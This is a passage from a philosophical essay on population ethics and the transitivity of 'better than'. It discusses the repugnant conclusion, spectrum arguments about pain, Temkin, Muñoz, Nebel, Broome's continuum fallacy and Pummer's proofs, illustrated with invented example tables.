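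They reached these claims through different arguments, and some reject the others' arguments. Some distrust the intuition for Huemer's reasons. Others think that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning outside a particular context. Others say that a theory may imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice. Huemer agrees, because severe crowding would reduce average welfare so much that total welfare would peak long before lives became barely worth living.

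The statement also quotes Parfit, who late in his career called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible."

Critics complained that the statement contained little new argument and relied on its signatories' reputations, and they pointed out that nobody had surveyed the philosophers who disagreed. Defenders replied that the first claim is a substantive position, and that a field that has spent decades trying to avoid one conclusion may need to hear old arguments again. The critics are right that a list of signatures is weak evidence, but the impossibility theorems give the first claim much stronger support. If every ranking of populations violates some compelling condition, then violating one, including any that Huemer relies on, can't be enough to rule a ranking out.

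### Does the intuition survive careful imagination?

Parfit imagined a better version of Z, in which everyone enjoys one of the best things in life once and the rest of life is muzak and potatoes. In a passage that Tännsjö quotes, Parfit finds it "still hard to believe" that this world would be better than ten billion excellent lives, although he finds the belief less repugnant than before. Tännsjö thinks this shows that Parfit was really worried about losing the best things, not about large numbers of people with low welfare. That can't be the whole explanation, since Parfit still had doubts when the best things remained.

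We can also test the intuition with smaller numbers. On the total view, 1,001 people at a welfare of 1 are better than ten people at 100. Anyone can picture a village of 1,001 people, so if the ten excellent lives still seem better, the size of the numbers doesn't explain why. Self-interest and trouble imagining drab lives might. The preference about Rachels's nine headaches is harder to explain away, because none of the headaches lasts longer than a day and the people who preferred the longest and mildest one had experienced migraine themselves. That preference concerns their own interests, so self-interest can't distort it as it might distort a comparison of populations.

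### The shortcut behind the steps

The step judgements may be mistaken too. In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore discuss a procedure studied by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Someone comparing two options in two respects first checks whether one option is better in both. If neither is, they look for a respect in which the options are similar, ignore it, and choose the option that is better in the other respect. They use some other rule only if this fails. When the procedure works, it saves them the effort of deciding how much of one thing is worth how much of another.

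The procedure can produce a cycle, as in this example of three job applicants, which Voorhoeve and Binmore adapted from Tversky.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a difference of one point counts as similar, and the employer chooses by intelligence when applicants are dissimilar in both intelligence and experience. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses X for experience. The employer chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by two points in intelligence, so the employer chooses Z over X. In some of Tversky's experiments, about a third of the subjects gave less weight to dimensions on which the options were similar, and these subjects were prone to such cycles.

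In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'*, Voorhoeve (2007) uses this shortcut to explain why people compare neighbouring pains by duration, but compare torture with a hangnail by intensity.

In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* (2018), Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace tested whether people also use the shortcut in moral choices. They asked 82 people, mostly students, which of two groups of patients Britain's National Health Service should treat. Each group's well-being without treatment was a number between 0 (death) and 1 (perfect health). Some pairs looked similar in the harm each person would suffer but not in the number of people. In an invented example, the choice is between curing thirty people who would otherwise be at 0.90 and curing fifty who would otherwise be at 0.95. The thirty are worse off, and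 curing them produces a larger total gain, 3 against 2.5, so utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worst off should all choose them. The researchers estimated that somewhat more than 40% of their subjects used the shortcut, which led to choices that no standard theory of justice supports.

This is a small study, and its authors designed pairs on which the shortcut would give the wrong answer. In the pain series, by contrast, even someone who carefully multiplies intensity by duration will prefer the shorter pain when torture becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The experiment therefore gives us a reason to check the step judgements without the shortcut, but it doesn't show that they are false.

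### Can a debunking argument favour one side?

Huemer's own evidence can also be used against the steps. He cites a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, in which people were more willing to wear seat belts when they heard the lifetime risk of injury in a traffic accident than when they heard the risk per trip. Huemer takes this to show that we overlook small quantities that add up, such as the value of a great many drab lives. But ignoring the risk of each trip is also like ignoring a slight loss of quality at each step and then being surprised by the total.

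But the shortcut can't explain why people accept Huemer's two comparisons, since welfare levels of 101 and 3 are not similar. The series about pain in a single life has no obvious two-step counterpart, because it has no new people to add. The case against the endpoint judgement is therefore stronger for populations than for pain.

Finding the psychological cause of a judgement does not automatically discredit it. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. Voorhoeve and colleagues note that some psychologists have tried to explain this view as mere loss aversion, our tendency to mind losses more than we value equal gains. Several philosophers reply that the view reflects a real moral difference. Likewise, people may give a large difference in duration more weight than a slight difference in intensity because it deserves more.

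Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, thinks spectrum arguments show that our intuitions are "chaotic and inconsistent", and so give us reason to doubt that our judgements about particular pairs track any independent moral truth. He has more confidence in consistency and transitivity. But someone who distrusts all judgements about pairs can't use the steps to overturn the endpoint judgement, because transitivity alone implies nothing about torture and hangnails.

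## Can "better than" run in a circle?

Someone who trusts the step judgements as much as the endpoint judgement can keep them all and give up transitivity, as Rachels does. On this view, the pain series is a cycle. Nebel calls people who accept such cycles "cyclists".

Anyone who thinks "better than" can run in a circle needs to explain how this is possible. "Taller than" can't, because each person has one height and all heights lie on a single scale. If each outcome had an amount of goodness in the same way, "better than" couldn't run in a circle either. So we need to know whether outcomes do have amounts of goodness that lie on a single scale.

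### Two pictures of goodness

According to what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains, such as welfare, equality and justice, and on how these fit together. To judge an outcome, we weigh everything in it that matters. An outcome's goodness may be imprecise. In Temkin's example, an outcome might have 1,013 units of goodness, or there might be no fact more exact than that it has between 1,003 and 1,023. But its goodness doesn't change when we compare it with a different outcome.

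If a single number measures how good each outcome is, then "better than" is transitive, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. Two other principles that economists and philosophers rely on also follow: adding a third option doesn't change which of two options is better, and two equally good options compare in the same way with any third. Someone who gives up the Internal Aspects View to escape the puzzle about pain puts all three principles at risk.

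On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter, or how much they matter, can vary with the outcomes we are comparing. Duration, for example, matters a great deal when we compare torture with a slightly milder pain, but very little when we compare torture with a hangnail. So we can take account of everything relevant to each comparison and still reach verdicts that don't form a single ranking from best to worst.

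This describes the judgements about pain well but gives us little reason to believe them, since they are what we wanted to explain. Temkin therefore looks for comparative ideals elsewhere. His main example is the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, we should make the people who will exist whatever we do as well off as possible, and we can ignore people whose existence depends on our choice, except that we should avoid harming them. The view holds that we harm such a person only if that person would have been better off in another available outcome.

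Suppose ten billion people live on a planet at welfare level 1,000 and could bring ten billion settlers into existence on another planet. The table uses Temkin's numbers with invented names for the outcomes.

| Outcome | Existing people | Settlers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 1,000 | none |
| Trade | 1,100 | 800 |
| Sacrifice | 800 | 1,100 |

If the choice is between Stay and Trade, Trade is better, because the existing people gain and the settlers have good lives. If the choice is between Stay and Sacrifice, Stay is better, because the existing people would lose 200 units each, and creating happy settlers doesn't make up for that. By transitivity, Trade should be better than Sacrifice. But if those two are the only options, the same twenty billion people will exist either way, and the outcomes are mirror images. They seem equally good, and if they are, transitivity fails without a cycle.

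This example persuades only people who accept the Narrow Person-Affecting View. Horta points out that it has no force for someone who thinks it doesn't matter which people enjoy the welfare in an outcome. He also describes other principles that give weight to existing people without threatening transitivity. Temkin himself admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View gives implausible results in some cases, such as Parfit's case of the woman who could wait to conceive a healthier child. On this view, she has no reason to wait for the sake of either child.

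Temkin is now more cautious than those who hold that "better than" can run in a circle. He still cannot choose between transitivity and the two Standard Views, and he compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who catches each falling one by dropping another. The Essentially Comparative View shows how transitivity could be false, but he leaves open whether it is false.

### A circle made of fixed scores

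Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that "better than" can form a cycle even if each thing's value stays the same from one comparison to the next. The Internal Aspects View rules out cycles only if values also lie on a single line, like marks on a ruler. But a thing's value might have several dimensions, and we might combine them in some way other than adding them up.

He adapts a voting puzzle, named after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet, in which a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In one of his versions, three philosophers have fixed scores for depth, elegance and funniness.

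| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

If we add the scores, Dina is best and Fumi is worst. Suppose instead that one philosopher is better than another if she scores higher on most dimensions. Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. This is a cycle, even though the scores never change and every dimension counts equally in every comparison.

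This is a bad rule for judging philosophers, because it ignores how much better one is than another. Fumi would still beat Dina even if Dina's score for depth were a million. Muñoz agrees, and uses the rule only to show that internal values don't guarantee transitivity. He also explores the bolder hypothesis that this kind of complexity can account for every alleged cycle, including the one that leads to the repugnant conclusion.

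We can build a similar rule for the pain series by giving each pain two fixed numbers, one for intensity and one for duration. If two intensities differ by one point, the shorter pain is better. If they differ by more than twenty points, the milder pain is better. With the invented intensities from 26 down to 1, this makes every item from A to Y better than the next, and Z better than A. Muñoz would presumably call this rule internal, because the numbers never change. Temkin would presumably call it comparative, because duration matters in some comparisons and not in others. So their disagreement about pain may be largely about what to call the rule. They disagree about more than the name in the case of majority rule, where no dimension gains or loses importance. In his book, Temkin allowed that there might be room for a view like Muñoz's but set the possibility aside. In a reply to Ingmar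 Persson, Temkin (2014) still ties failures of transitivity to the Essentially Comparative View.

### Does the meaning of "better" settle it?

Huemer thinks that cycles of betterness are impossible. He argues that "better" means "having a higher degree of goodness", and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. If both claims are true, "better than" must be transitive, just as "taller than" is. Broome also thinks transitivity is true by definition, and Nagel, Scanlon and Parfit once agreed.

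Temkin grants that people may use "better" in this way. But in his own sense of the word, which is about how we have most reason to rank things, transitivity depends on what reasons there are, and we can't learn that from a definition. Huemer accepts that such a concept could exist but doesn't find it when he reflects on his own idea of goodness.

Muñoz's example shows that Huemer also needs degrees of goodness to lie on a single line. Huemer could fairly answer that a set of three scores ranked by majority rule isn't a degree of anything. But the puzzle would remain even if he were right about the word "better", because a defender of cycles could say instead that we have most reason to choose A over B, B over C, and so on to Z, and most reason to choose Z over A.

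Huemer's other reason for accepting transitivity is that nearly everyone finds it obvious, including people who disagree about almost everything else in ethics. He trusts this abstract intuition more than our emotional reactions to torture and hangnails, which he thinks don't respond adequately to large quantities. As in his defence of the repugnant conclusion, he still has to explain why the abstract intuition about each step is also reliable.

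### The money pump

The best-known practical argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a student judges the three philosophers by majority rule and has a ticket to hear Fumi. She thinks hearing Ellie would be better than hearing Fumi, hearing Dina better than hearing Ellie, and hearing Fumi better than hearing Dina. She has $100, and a ticket seller charges $1 for each exchange, less than any of the improvements is worth to her.

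| Trade | Ticket after the trade | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Fumi | $100 |
| 1 | Ellie | $99 |
| 2 | Dina | $98 |
| 3 | Fumi | $97 |

Every trade was an improvement by her own standards, but she now has the ticket she started with and three dollars less. After 33 rounds, she would have one dollar. The same thing could happen to someone who faces two years of torture and accepts the whole pain series. He pays to exchange the torture for the hangnail, then pays again for each slightly worse but much shorter pain, and after 26 payments he faces the torture again. Huemer infers that at least one of the judgements that led to the trades must be false.

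One objection, from Block and Barnett's *Transitivity and the Money Pump* (2012), is that the trades happen at different times and the person's tastes may have changed in between. Hudík (2012), in *Transitivity*, rightly replies that this is an objection to the assumption that preferences are stable. We can suppose that the student's judgements stay the same throughout.

A better reply is that she can think ahead. Suppose she knows that the seller will make these three offers in this order and will leave if she refuses one. She can see that if she gets the ticket for Dina, she will exchange it for Fumi. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with Fumi and $97, while refusing it would leave her with Ellie and $99. She refuses, having paid one dollar for one improvement. This protects her only because the offers end and she can predict them.

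A third reply is that treating the pump's result as proof of a mistake, as Huemer does, assumes that believers in cycles are wrong. The student has made three improvements in a row and ended up worse off, but someone who believes in cycles already accepts that this can happen, absurd as it sounds. In his 2012 book, Temkin argued that someone who is vulnerable to a money pump is not necessarily irrational, and even Voorhoeve, who defends transitivity, is sympathetic to this view. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), Baumann goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

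The money pump also works only against people who accept cycles. Nebel describes someone who thinks A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A and C can't be ranked against each other. This breaks transitivity, but a trader can't lead this person in a circle through trades they consider strict improvements, because they don't think C is better than A.

Huemer has a different argument, which involves no trading. He uses a hundred pains, but four are enough to show how it works. Suppose P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. Since P is better than Q and R is better than S, suffering both P and R seems better than suffering both Q and S. But Q is better than R and S is better than P, so suffering both Q and S also seems better than suffering both P and R.

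Cyclists can't accept this result, because if one thing is better than another in a given context, the other can't also be better than it, as Temkin agrees in *Reply to Horta* (2014). So they have to deny that replacing each part of a collection with something better always improves the whole. Temkin has an example that casts doubt on principles of this sort. In one world, everyone spends a day in Hell and then eternity in Heaven, but new people arrive so quickly that every day there are twice as many people in Hell as in Heaven. In the other world, everyone spends a day in Heaven and then eternity in Hell, and every day there are twice as many people in Heaven as in Hell. The second world is better on each day, but the first is better for each person. It therefore can't be true both that a world is better if it is better on each day and that a world is better if it is better for each person,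 though both principles look obvious. But the example depends on an infinite number of people and days, and it is much harder to see how replacing each part with something better could fail to improve a collection of four pains.

### Can something good be worse than something that isn't?

Nebel argues that cyclists have to give up more than transitivity. His argument relies on two principles: anything better than a good thing is also good, and anything worse than a bad thing is also bad. He then combines the pleasure series and the pain series into one. The lives are equally long and, apart from the experiences in the table, neutral.

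| Item | Pleasure | Pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | about 100 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | about 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly milder |
| Y | 6 years, slightly less intense than ecstasy | about 17 million years, slightly worse than in Z |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | about 34 million years, mild |

At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The cyclist judges both changes to be for the worse, and so judges each item worse than the one before. But Z seems better than A, because it has ecstasy instead of mild pleasure and mild pain instead of agony.

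Suppose someone thinks that "better than" can run in a circle and that no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a year of agony. They should also say that A is bad, and that Z is good because its ecstasy outweighs any amount of mild pain. But by the second principle, anything worse than something bad is also bad. A is bad and B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad. After twenty-five such inferences, Z is bad, which contradicts the claim that Z is good. None of these inferences uses transitivity, so giving up transitivity doesn't remove the contradiction.

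To keep the judgements about A and Z, the cyclist must say that somewhere in the series a good life comes right after one that isn't good. Since each life is worse than the one before, that good life is worse than the one that isn't good. The only other way to keep the step judgements is to say that nothing is good or bad. Nebel finds this absurd, because a year of agony is obviously bad.

Temkin might deny that the tests for "good" and "better" have to match. In his book, he makes a similar claim about hair. A series of heads begins with one covered evenly with hair, and each later head has much more hair, spread slightly less evenly. Each head seems hairier than the last, but eventually one has a bald spot six inches wide and doesn't seem hairy at all. Nebel doesn't see why the amount of hair should count towards being hairier but not towards being hairy.

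Nebel has a further argument that applies only to goodness. If an outcome is good, we have strong reasons to want it, and if another is better, we have even stronger reasons to want that one. If the better outcome weren't good, we might have reason to want the first outcome and to prefer the better one to it, but no strong reason to want the better one. Nebel doubts that anyone could have this combination of attitudes, let alone rationally.

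A cyclist can try to weaken this objection by saying that "good" works like "tall", so a life is good only by comparison with some standard. Nebel answers that the problem returns once we pick a standard, such as an outcome with no sentient beings. A is worse than this empty outcome and Z is better than it, yet each item is worse than the one before. But if "good" just means "better than the empty outcome", the principle about good things is a special case of transitivity. It implies that if x is better than the empty outcome and y is better than x, then y is better than the empty outcome. Someone who has already rejected transitivity can reject this too. Nebel's argument is therefore strongest for people who think that some things are good or bad without any comparison, and most people think this about agony.

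### Choosing without transitivity

Without transitivity, Temkin's car buyer can't rely on comparing two models at a time and discarding the worse one. Suppose a prize committee decides by majority rule, and majorities prefer Dina to Ellie, Ellie to Fumi, and Fumi to Dina. If the committee compares Dina with Ellie first, Dina goes through and loses to Fumi. If it starts with Ellie and Fumi, Dina wins, and if it starts with Fumi and Dina, Ellie wins. Whoever sets the order of comparison can therefore choose the winner.

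The committee could compare every pair, but this takes much more work. The car buyer would need 21 comparisons instead of six to cover seven models, and someone choosing among the 26 pains would need 325 instead of 25. Even then, if the options form a cycle, none of them is best. Someone who accepts cycles also can't fall back on choosing something good over something that isn't, because in Nebel's series the good option may be the worse of the two.

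Voorhoeve thinks we can accept that goodness depends on the alternatives and still keep transitivity. Suppose we can save one young person from death, ten thousand people from a considerable impairment, or billions of people from a very slight one. On a view he considers, saving the ten thousand is better than saving the one, and saving the billions is better than saving the ten thousand. But saving the one is better than saving the billions, because a very slight impairment is too trivial to count when someone's life is at stake. These judgments seem to form a cycle, but Voorhoeve treats helping the billions when nobody is dying and helping them while letting someone die as two different options, because on this view the difference matters morally. From best to worst, the options are then helping the billions when nobody is dying, saving the ten thousand, saving the one, and helping the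 billions while letting someone die.

Temkin objects that we then can't describe an option until we know the alternatives, so we lose the main advantage of comparing options two at a time. Voorhoeve answers that this is less inconvenient than it sounds. Once we know that someone's life is at stake, we can mark which other claims are too trivial to count, and then compare the options in pairs as before.

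Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticizes attempts to save the rules of rational choice by redescribing outcomes. One danger is that if any difference in the alternatives could turn one option into two, no set of choices would violate transitivity, and the principle would be empty. Voorhoeve avoids this by counting only differences that the moral view in question treats as reasons for choice. For the pain series, he relies on his doubts about the intuitions and doesn't use this method.

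Horta objects that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the puzzle. Someone who gives it up may be able to choose between two neighbouring pains, but still faces the puzzle when looking for the best outcome in the whole series. According to Horta, rejecting transitivity makes a solution harder to find, if not impossible.

Temkin largely agrees, but he denies that this counts against the view. If there is no best outcome in the series, it is better to know that than to keep looking for one, just as Socrates was wiser than others because he knew how little he knew. We might then look to duties or virtues for guidance instead of the goodness of outcomes. Temkin isn't confident that this would work, because he and the philosopher Morten Dahlback have found similar spectrum arguments that cause trouble for theories of duty and virtue.

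Temkin also rejects Horta's suggestion that our conflicting judgements should make us doubt that there are moral truths. He compares the conflict to *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a mother must choose which of her two children the Nazis will kill. Someone may think that the mother has compelling reasons to save each child and that whatever she does will be wrong. It doesn't follow that there are no reasons, since she clearly has reason not to let both children die.

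Temkin is right that a view can be unhelpful and still be true. But the comparison with Sophie also shows how much the cyclist has to accept. Sophie's situation is terrible partly because it is so rare, and she at least knows which option is worst. If the cyclist is right, anyone who has to choose one item from the pain series must choose something worse than another option, even if they choose the hangnail.

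## Can a precise ranking resist the chain of steps?

Cyclists give up transitivity because they think the step judgements together lead to the wrong end of the series, but the steps may not lead there. A ranking can be transitive, complete (of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good), and sharp, with no borderline cases. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that such a ranking can include everything Parfit found plausible about trading quality for numbers and still put excellent lives above any number of drab ones.

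### Improvements that never reach the bottom

The fallacy in the title is to assume that a continuously varying quantity, such as length, will eventually reach any given lower level if it keeps falling. The pains, for example, never become as mild as a hangnail if each step covers only half of the remaining distance.

Broome thinks Parfit made this mistake in the continuum argument. Parfit's premise guarantees a better and larger population with a slightly lower quality of life, then another, and so on. But it doesn't fix how far quality falls at each step, so it doesn't guarantee that quality ever falls to that of a life barely worth living.

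The following formula is an invented illustration and not Broome's own. Suppose that everyone in a population has the same quality of life, q, and that there are n billion people. Let the value of the population be

q × n/(n + 1)

The fraction n/(n + 1) is a half for one billion people and three quarters for three billion, and it approaches 1 as the population grows. So adding people always adds value, but the value never reaches q.

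| Quality | People (billions) | Value | The next drop in quality must be less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| 70 | 9 | 63 | 7 |
| 66 | 32 | 64 | 2 |

Each population is better than the one above it, although its members are worse off. The series can always continue because a population's value is lower than its quality. We can pick a new quality between the two, and a large enough population at that quality will have a higher value than the old population. For example, we can go from the last row to 65 billion people at 65, whose value is just over 64.

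Yet quality can never fall to 50. The first population has a value of 50, and no population with a quality of 50 or below can match that, because its value would have to be lower than its quality. In this series the limit is higher, because each improvement raises the value that the next population has to beat. No population after the fourth row can have a quality of 64 or less.

The formula gives every population a number, so the ranking is complete, sharp and transitive. It also satisfies Broome's three other assumptions about rankings of populations: raising everyone's quality of life is better, adding people above some level of quality doesn't make things worse, and adding people below some level doesn't make things better. So Parfit's premise and these assumptions together don't entail the repugnant conclusion. Parfit thought he had to reject the premise, and that he could plausibly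 do so only if "better than" is imprecise. If Broome has read the premise correctly, Parfit didn't need to reject it or to claim that "better than" is imprecise.

### Where the limit comes from

On the total view, too, extra people make up for less and less lost quality as the population grows, so the diminishing effect of extra people in the formula is not in itself a reason to think the formula is rigged. The next table gives the quality that a population must exceed to be better than one billion people at quality 100.

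| People (billions) | Total view | Invented formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 50.05 |

When graphed, both columns fall steeply at first and then flatten out. The total view's curve flattens towards 0, so it eventually falls below the level of any given life worth living. The other curve flattens towards 50. A line that a curve approaches in this way without reaching it is called an asymptote, and the dispute is about whether there is one above the level of drab lives.

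Parfit argued against views on which each further person adds less value than the last. Broome replies that an asymptote concerns only the order in which we rank populations, and that we could choose a numerical scale on which each extra person has the same value. The rate at which extra people make up for lost quality does have to fall, and it falls on any view that gives weight to both numbers and quality. If a billion more people always made up for the loss of one point of quality, enough people with miserable lives would be better than a billion people with excellent ones.

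The limit also depends on the population we start from, so we don't have to choose a welfare level that separates good lives from the rest. Under the invented formula, ten million people at welfare 100 have a value of about 0.99, and slightly more than 100 billion people at welfare 1 have a higher value. So no number of drab lives outranks a billion excellent ones, but enough drab lives outrank ten million excellent ones. Some people will dislike this, though Parfit stated the repugnant conclusion for a population of at least ten billion.

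Views that avoid the repugnant conclusion often have trouble with bad lives. The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is that, for a large population in great suffering, some larger population with lives almost worth living would be worse. The formula avoids this too. A billion people at −100 have a value of −50, while no number of people at −1 can have a value as low as −1. Broome shows that avoiding both conclusions is possible in general, because there can be one limit above lives barely worth living and another below lives almost worth living.

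### Zeno and the pain series

Broome acknowledges that Voorhoeve and Binmore had already raised his objection against the pain series in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*. Carlson gives an example of what can go wrong. Let x be the intensity of an extreme pain and y that of a very mild discomfort. There might be a pain of intensity y + x/n for every whole number n above 1. With the invented intensities from the pain series, 26 for torture and 1 for a hangnail, these pains would have intensities of 14, 9.7, 7.5, 6.2 and so on. The hundredth or thousandth would be very close to 1, but none would reach it.

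Carlson traces the problem to an ambiguity. Rachels and Temkin claim that any pain is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer. This could mean either of two things:

- For any pain, there is some small drop in intensity that a longer duration can outweigh.
- There is some small drop in intensity such that, for any pain, a longer duration can outweigh a drop of that size.

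On the first reading, the drop in intensity can shrink towards nothing as the series goes on, but on the second it can't. Carlson thinks the second reading is logically stronger but just as plausible. He also sees slight evidence that Temkin meant it, since Temkin described the intensity as decreasing "steadily".

Broome compares the two readings with an arrow in flight. Wherever the arrow is, there is some small distance that it still has to cover, but it hits the target because that distance shrinks to nothing. If there were one small distance that the arrow always still had to cover, it would never arrive. We can't expect our intuitions to respond reliably to such a subtle difference in word order, so whatever makes the stronger claim about small drops attractive may support only the weaker one.

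He is right that the two are easy to confuse. But we can test the stronger claim directly by fixing the size of the drop and then going through the series. A year of pain at 20 seems better than a thousand years at 19, and a year at 10 seems better than a thousand years at 9. The drop is the same each time and isn't chosen to suit the pain, so confusion about the order of the words can't be what makes these judgements attractive.

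Carlson's other reply was that people can distinguish only a finite number of pain levels, so a series that keeps falling must reach the lowest. Broome discusses a similar worry about welfare, which Arrhenius and Carlson raised with him. Physicists haven't ruled out that time comes in indivisible units, and if it does, welfare might too, in which case Parfit's argument would be valid.

Broome answers that such an esoteric fact of physics could make no difference to how we ought to live. If the units of welfare are that small, a ranking can follow almost the same curve as before and go flat only when the population is far larger than any that could exist. Parfit's premise would be false at that point, but it would remain true for all practical purposes. This reply is convincing for quantum physics but much less so for levels of pain that people can just tell apart. Those levels are far coarser,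 so we would notice where a ranking went flat between two of them. For example, if quality in the invented formula came only in whole numbers, the series in the first table would stop after one more step, because 65 billion people at 65 are better than any number of people at 64.

### What a finite series commits us to

Broome accepts that the repugnant conclusion follows from the stronger premise that there is a finite series of populations, from the excellent lives down to lives barely worth living, in which each population is better than the one before. He calls this premise Sequential Substitution and points out that, given transitivity, it is equivalent to the repugnant conclusion. The conclusion follows from such a series by transitivity, and if the conclusion is true, the first and last populations already form such a series on their own.

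The equivalence gives us no reason to be surer of one than of the other. People believe in the series because they think a certain small loss of quality can always be made up for, which they can test at one level after another without surveying the whole series. With the invented formula, we can start with a billion people at 100 and move to larger and larger populations, losing one point of quality each time. The first forty-nine steps can all be improvements, which takes us to 51. But if the population at 51 is better than the one we started with, no number of people at 50 is better than the population at 51. Someone who accepts the formula has to explain what is special about the fiftieth step, and can say only that it crosses the limit for the starting population.

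Broome also doubts that intuition supports even the weaker premise. He believes most non-philosophers think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad, in which case no increase in numbers could make up for a loss of quality. When economists assess a road-safety scheme, for example, they count the lives it saves but never the children the survivors will later have. This is a reason to be careful with Parfit's argument, but it doesn't help with the pain series, because extra years of pain are plainly worse for the person who suffers them.

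Parfit's addition route also supports the steps without starting from an intuition about small losses. It would turn 50 billion people at 51 into a vastly larger population at 50 in two moves, first adding people and then levelling everyone out, and both moves look like improvements. But by the invented formula no population at 50 is better than 50 billion people at 51, so anyone who extends the formula to unequal populations has to deny that both moves are improvements. Broome considers only populations in which everyone is equally well off and sets aside arguments from other premises. His paper therefore shows that Parfit's continuum argument needs a stronger premise, but it doesn't undermine the impossibility theorems.

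### When every neighbouring trade-off holds

Suppose there are finitely many levels of pain and the trade-off holds between every pair of neighbours. Pummer proved that no transitive ranking, however precise, can then avoid the endpoint. He takes a slight difference in intensity to be one that is barely perceptible and no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain. He keeps this meaning fixed throughout the argument, so the steps can't shrink.

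1. List the intensities in order from X1, which is torture, to Xk, which is a hangnail. Each is slightly lower than the one before.
2. Start with two years at X1. By the trade-off premise, some number of years at X2 is worse. Call it n2.
3. Apply the premise again to n2 years at X2. Some number of years at X3, which we can call n3, is worse than that.
4. Continue until you reach nk years at Xk. This takes k − 1 applications of the premise.
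5. Each item is worse than the one before, so by transitivity nk years of hangnail pain are worse than two years of torture.

We choose each number of years after the previous one, so the proof works however fast the numbers grow. Anyone who accepts transitivity and denies that hangnails can ever be worse than torture must say that the trade-off fails at some step, where no amount of the slightly milder pain is worse than a certain amount of the more severe one.

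Giving up transitivity may not avoid this. In Pummer's second proof, we compare every pain directly with two years of torture, not with its neighbours. Three years of torture are clearly worse than two. Suppose that if enough of one pain is worse than two years of torture, enough of a slightly milder pain is too. Then enough pain at X2 is worse than two years of torture, so enough pain at X3 is too, and so on down to the hangnail.

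Pummer thinks that anyone who accepts the original trade-off should accept this supposition. If extra years can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two neighbours, they should also do so when we compare each neighbour with the torture. A follower of the Essentially Comparative View can reply that duration counts for less when torture is one of the things we compare. But if enough torture is worse than two years of torture, and no amount of hangnail pain is, then somewhere in the series enough of one pain must be worse than the torture while no amount of the next pain is. The cyclist gave up transitivity to keep every trade-off, but still ends up with a line between two pains that are almost the same.

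### Weak and strong superiority

Such a line is a case of value superiority, the idea that some amount of one thing outranks any amount of another. One of Knutsson's examples is the claim that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. He also describes a view on which no amount of good can counterbalance certain bads, such as some forms of torture.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguish two kinds of superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. The same distinction applies to bads. Hardly anyone thinks that a second of torture is worse than a thousand years of hangnail pain, so strong superiority is implausible for torture. But the claim that two years of torture are worse than any amount of hangnail pain requires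 only weak superiority.

Pummer's proof also implies that if the ranking is complete and transitive, and two years of torture are worse than any amount of hangnail pain, then at least one pain in any finite series from one to the other must be weakly superior, as a bad, to its immediate neighbour. If the trade-off held at every step, some amount of hangnail pain would be at least as bad as the torture. Strong superiority doesn't have to hold between any neighbours.

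Under the invented formula, for example, 99 billion people at 100 have a value of exactly 99, which no number of people at 99 can reach. So lives at 100 are weakly superior to lives at 99. They aren't strongly superior, because one billion people at 100 have a value of 50 and two billion at 99 have a value of 66. The same holds for any two positive levels, however close together, but closer levels require more people at the higher level, such as 999 billion if the levels are 100 and 99.9.

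Broome sees nothing wrong with the claim that enough excellent lives outrank any number of drab ones, since it is only slightly stronger than denying the repugnant conclusion. He is more troubled by rankings with jumps, in which a tiny improvement in quality moves a population above a great many others at once. Lexical rankings have jumps. They work like a dictionary, in which the first letter settles the order and later letters only break ties. John Rawls, who introduced the idea, thought that such an ordering couldn't be strictly correct.

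The invented formula has no jumps. A trillion people with a quality of life of 50 have a value of 49.95. Raising their quality of life to 50.1 increases the value to about 50.05, just above that of one billion people at 100.

### How much can a tiny difference matter?

Pummer's main objection is that anyone who rejects the trade-off has to say that a barely perceptible difference in intensity between neighbouring cases can outweigh any difference in duration. He calls this hypersensitivity, and there are two ways to arrive at it.

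On one view, extra years count for less and less, and their total effect has a limit, as the effect of numbers does in the invented formula. Once a pain has lasted long enough, making it a trillion times longer hardly makes it worse, so a slight difference in intensity can easily outweigh the extra time. Pummer tests this with an example that he owes to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Eating a candy bar and then dying is better than dying at once. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

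- Heads, you die at once. Tails, you suffer for n years and then die.
- Heads, you eat a candy bar and then die. Tails, you suffer for some huge multiple of n years and then die.

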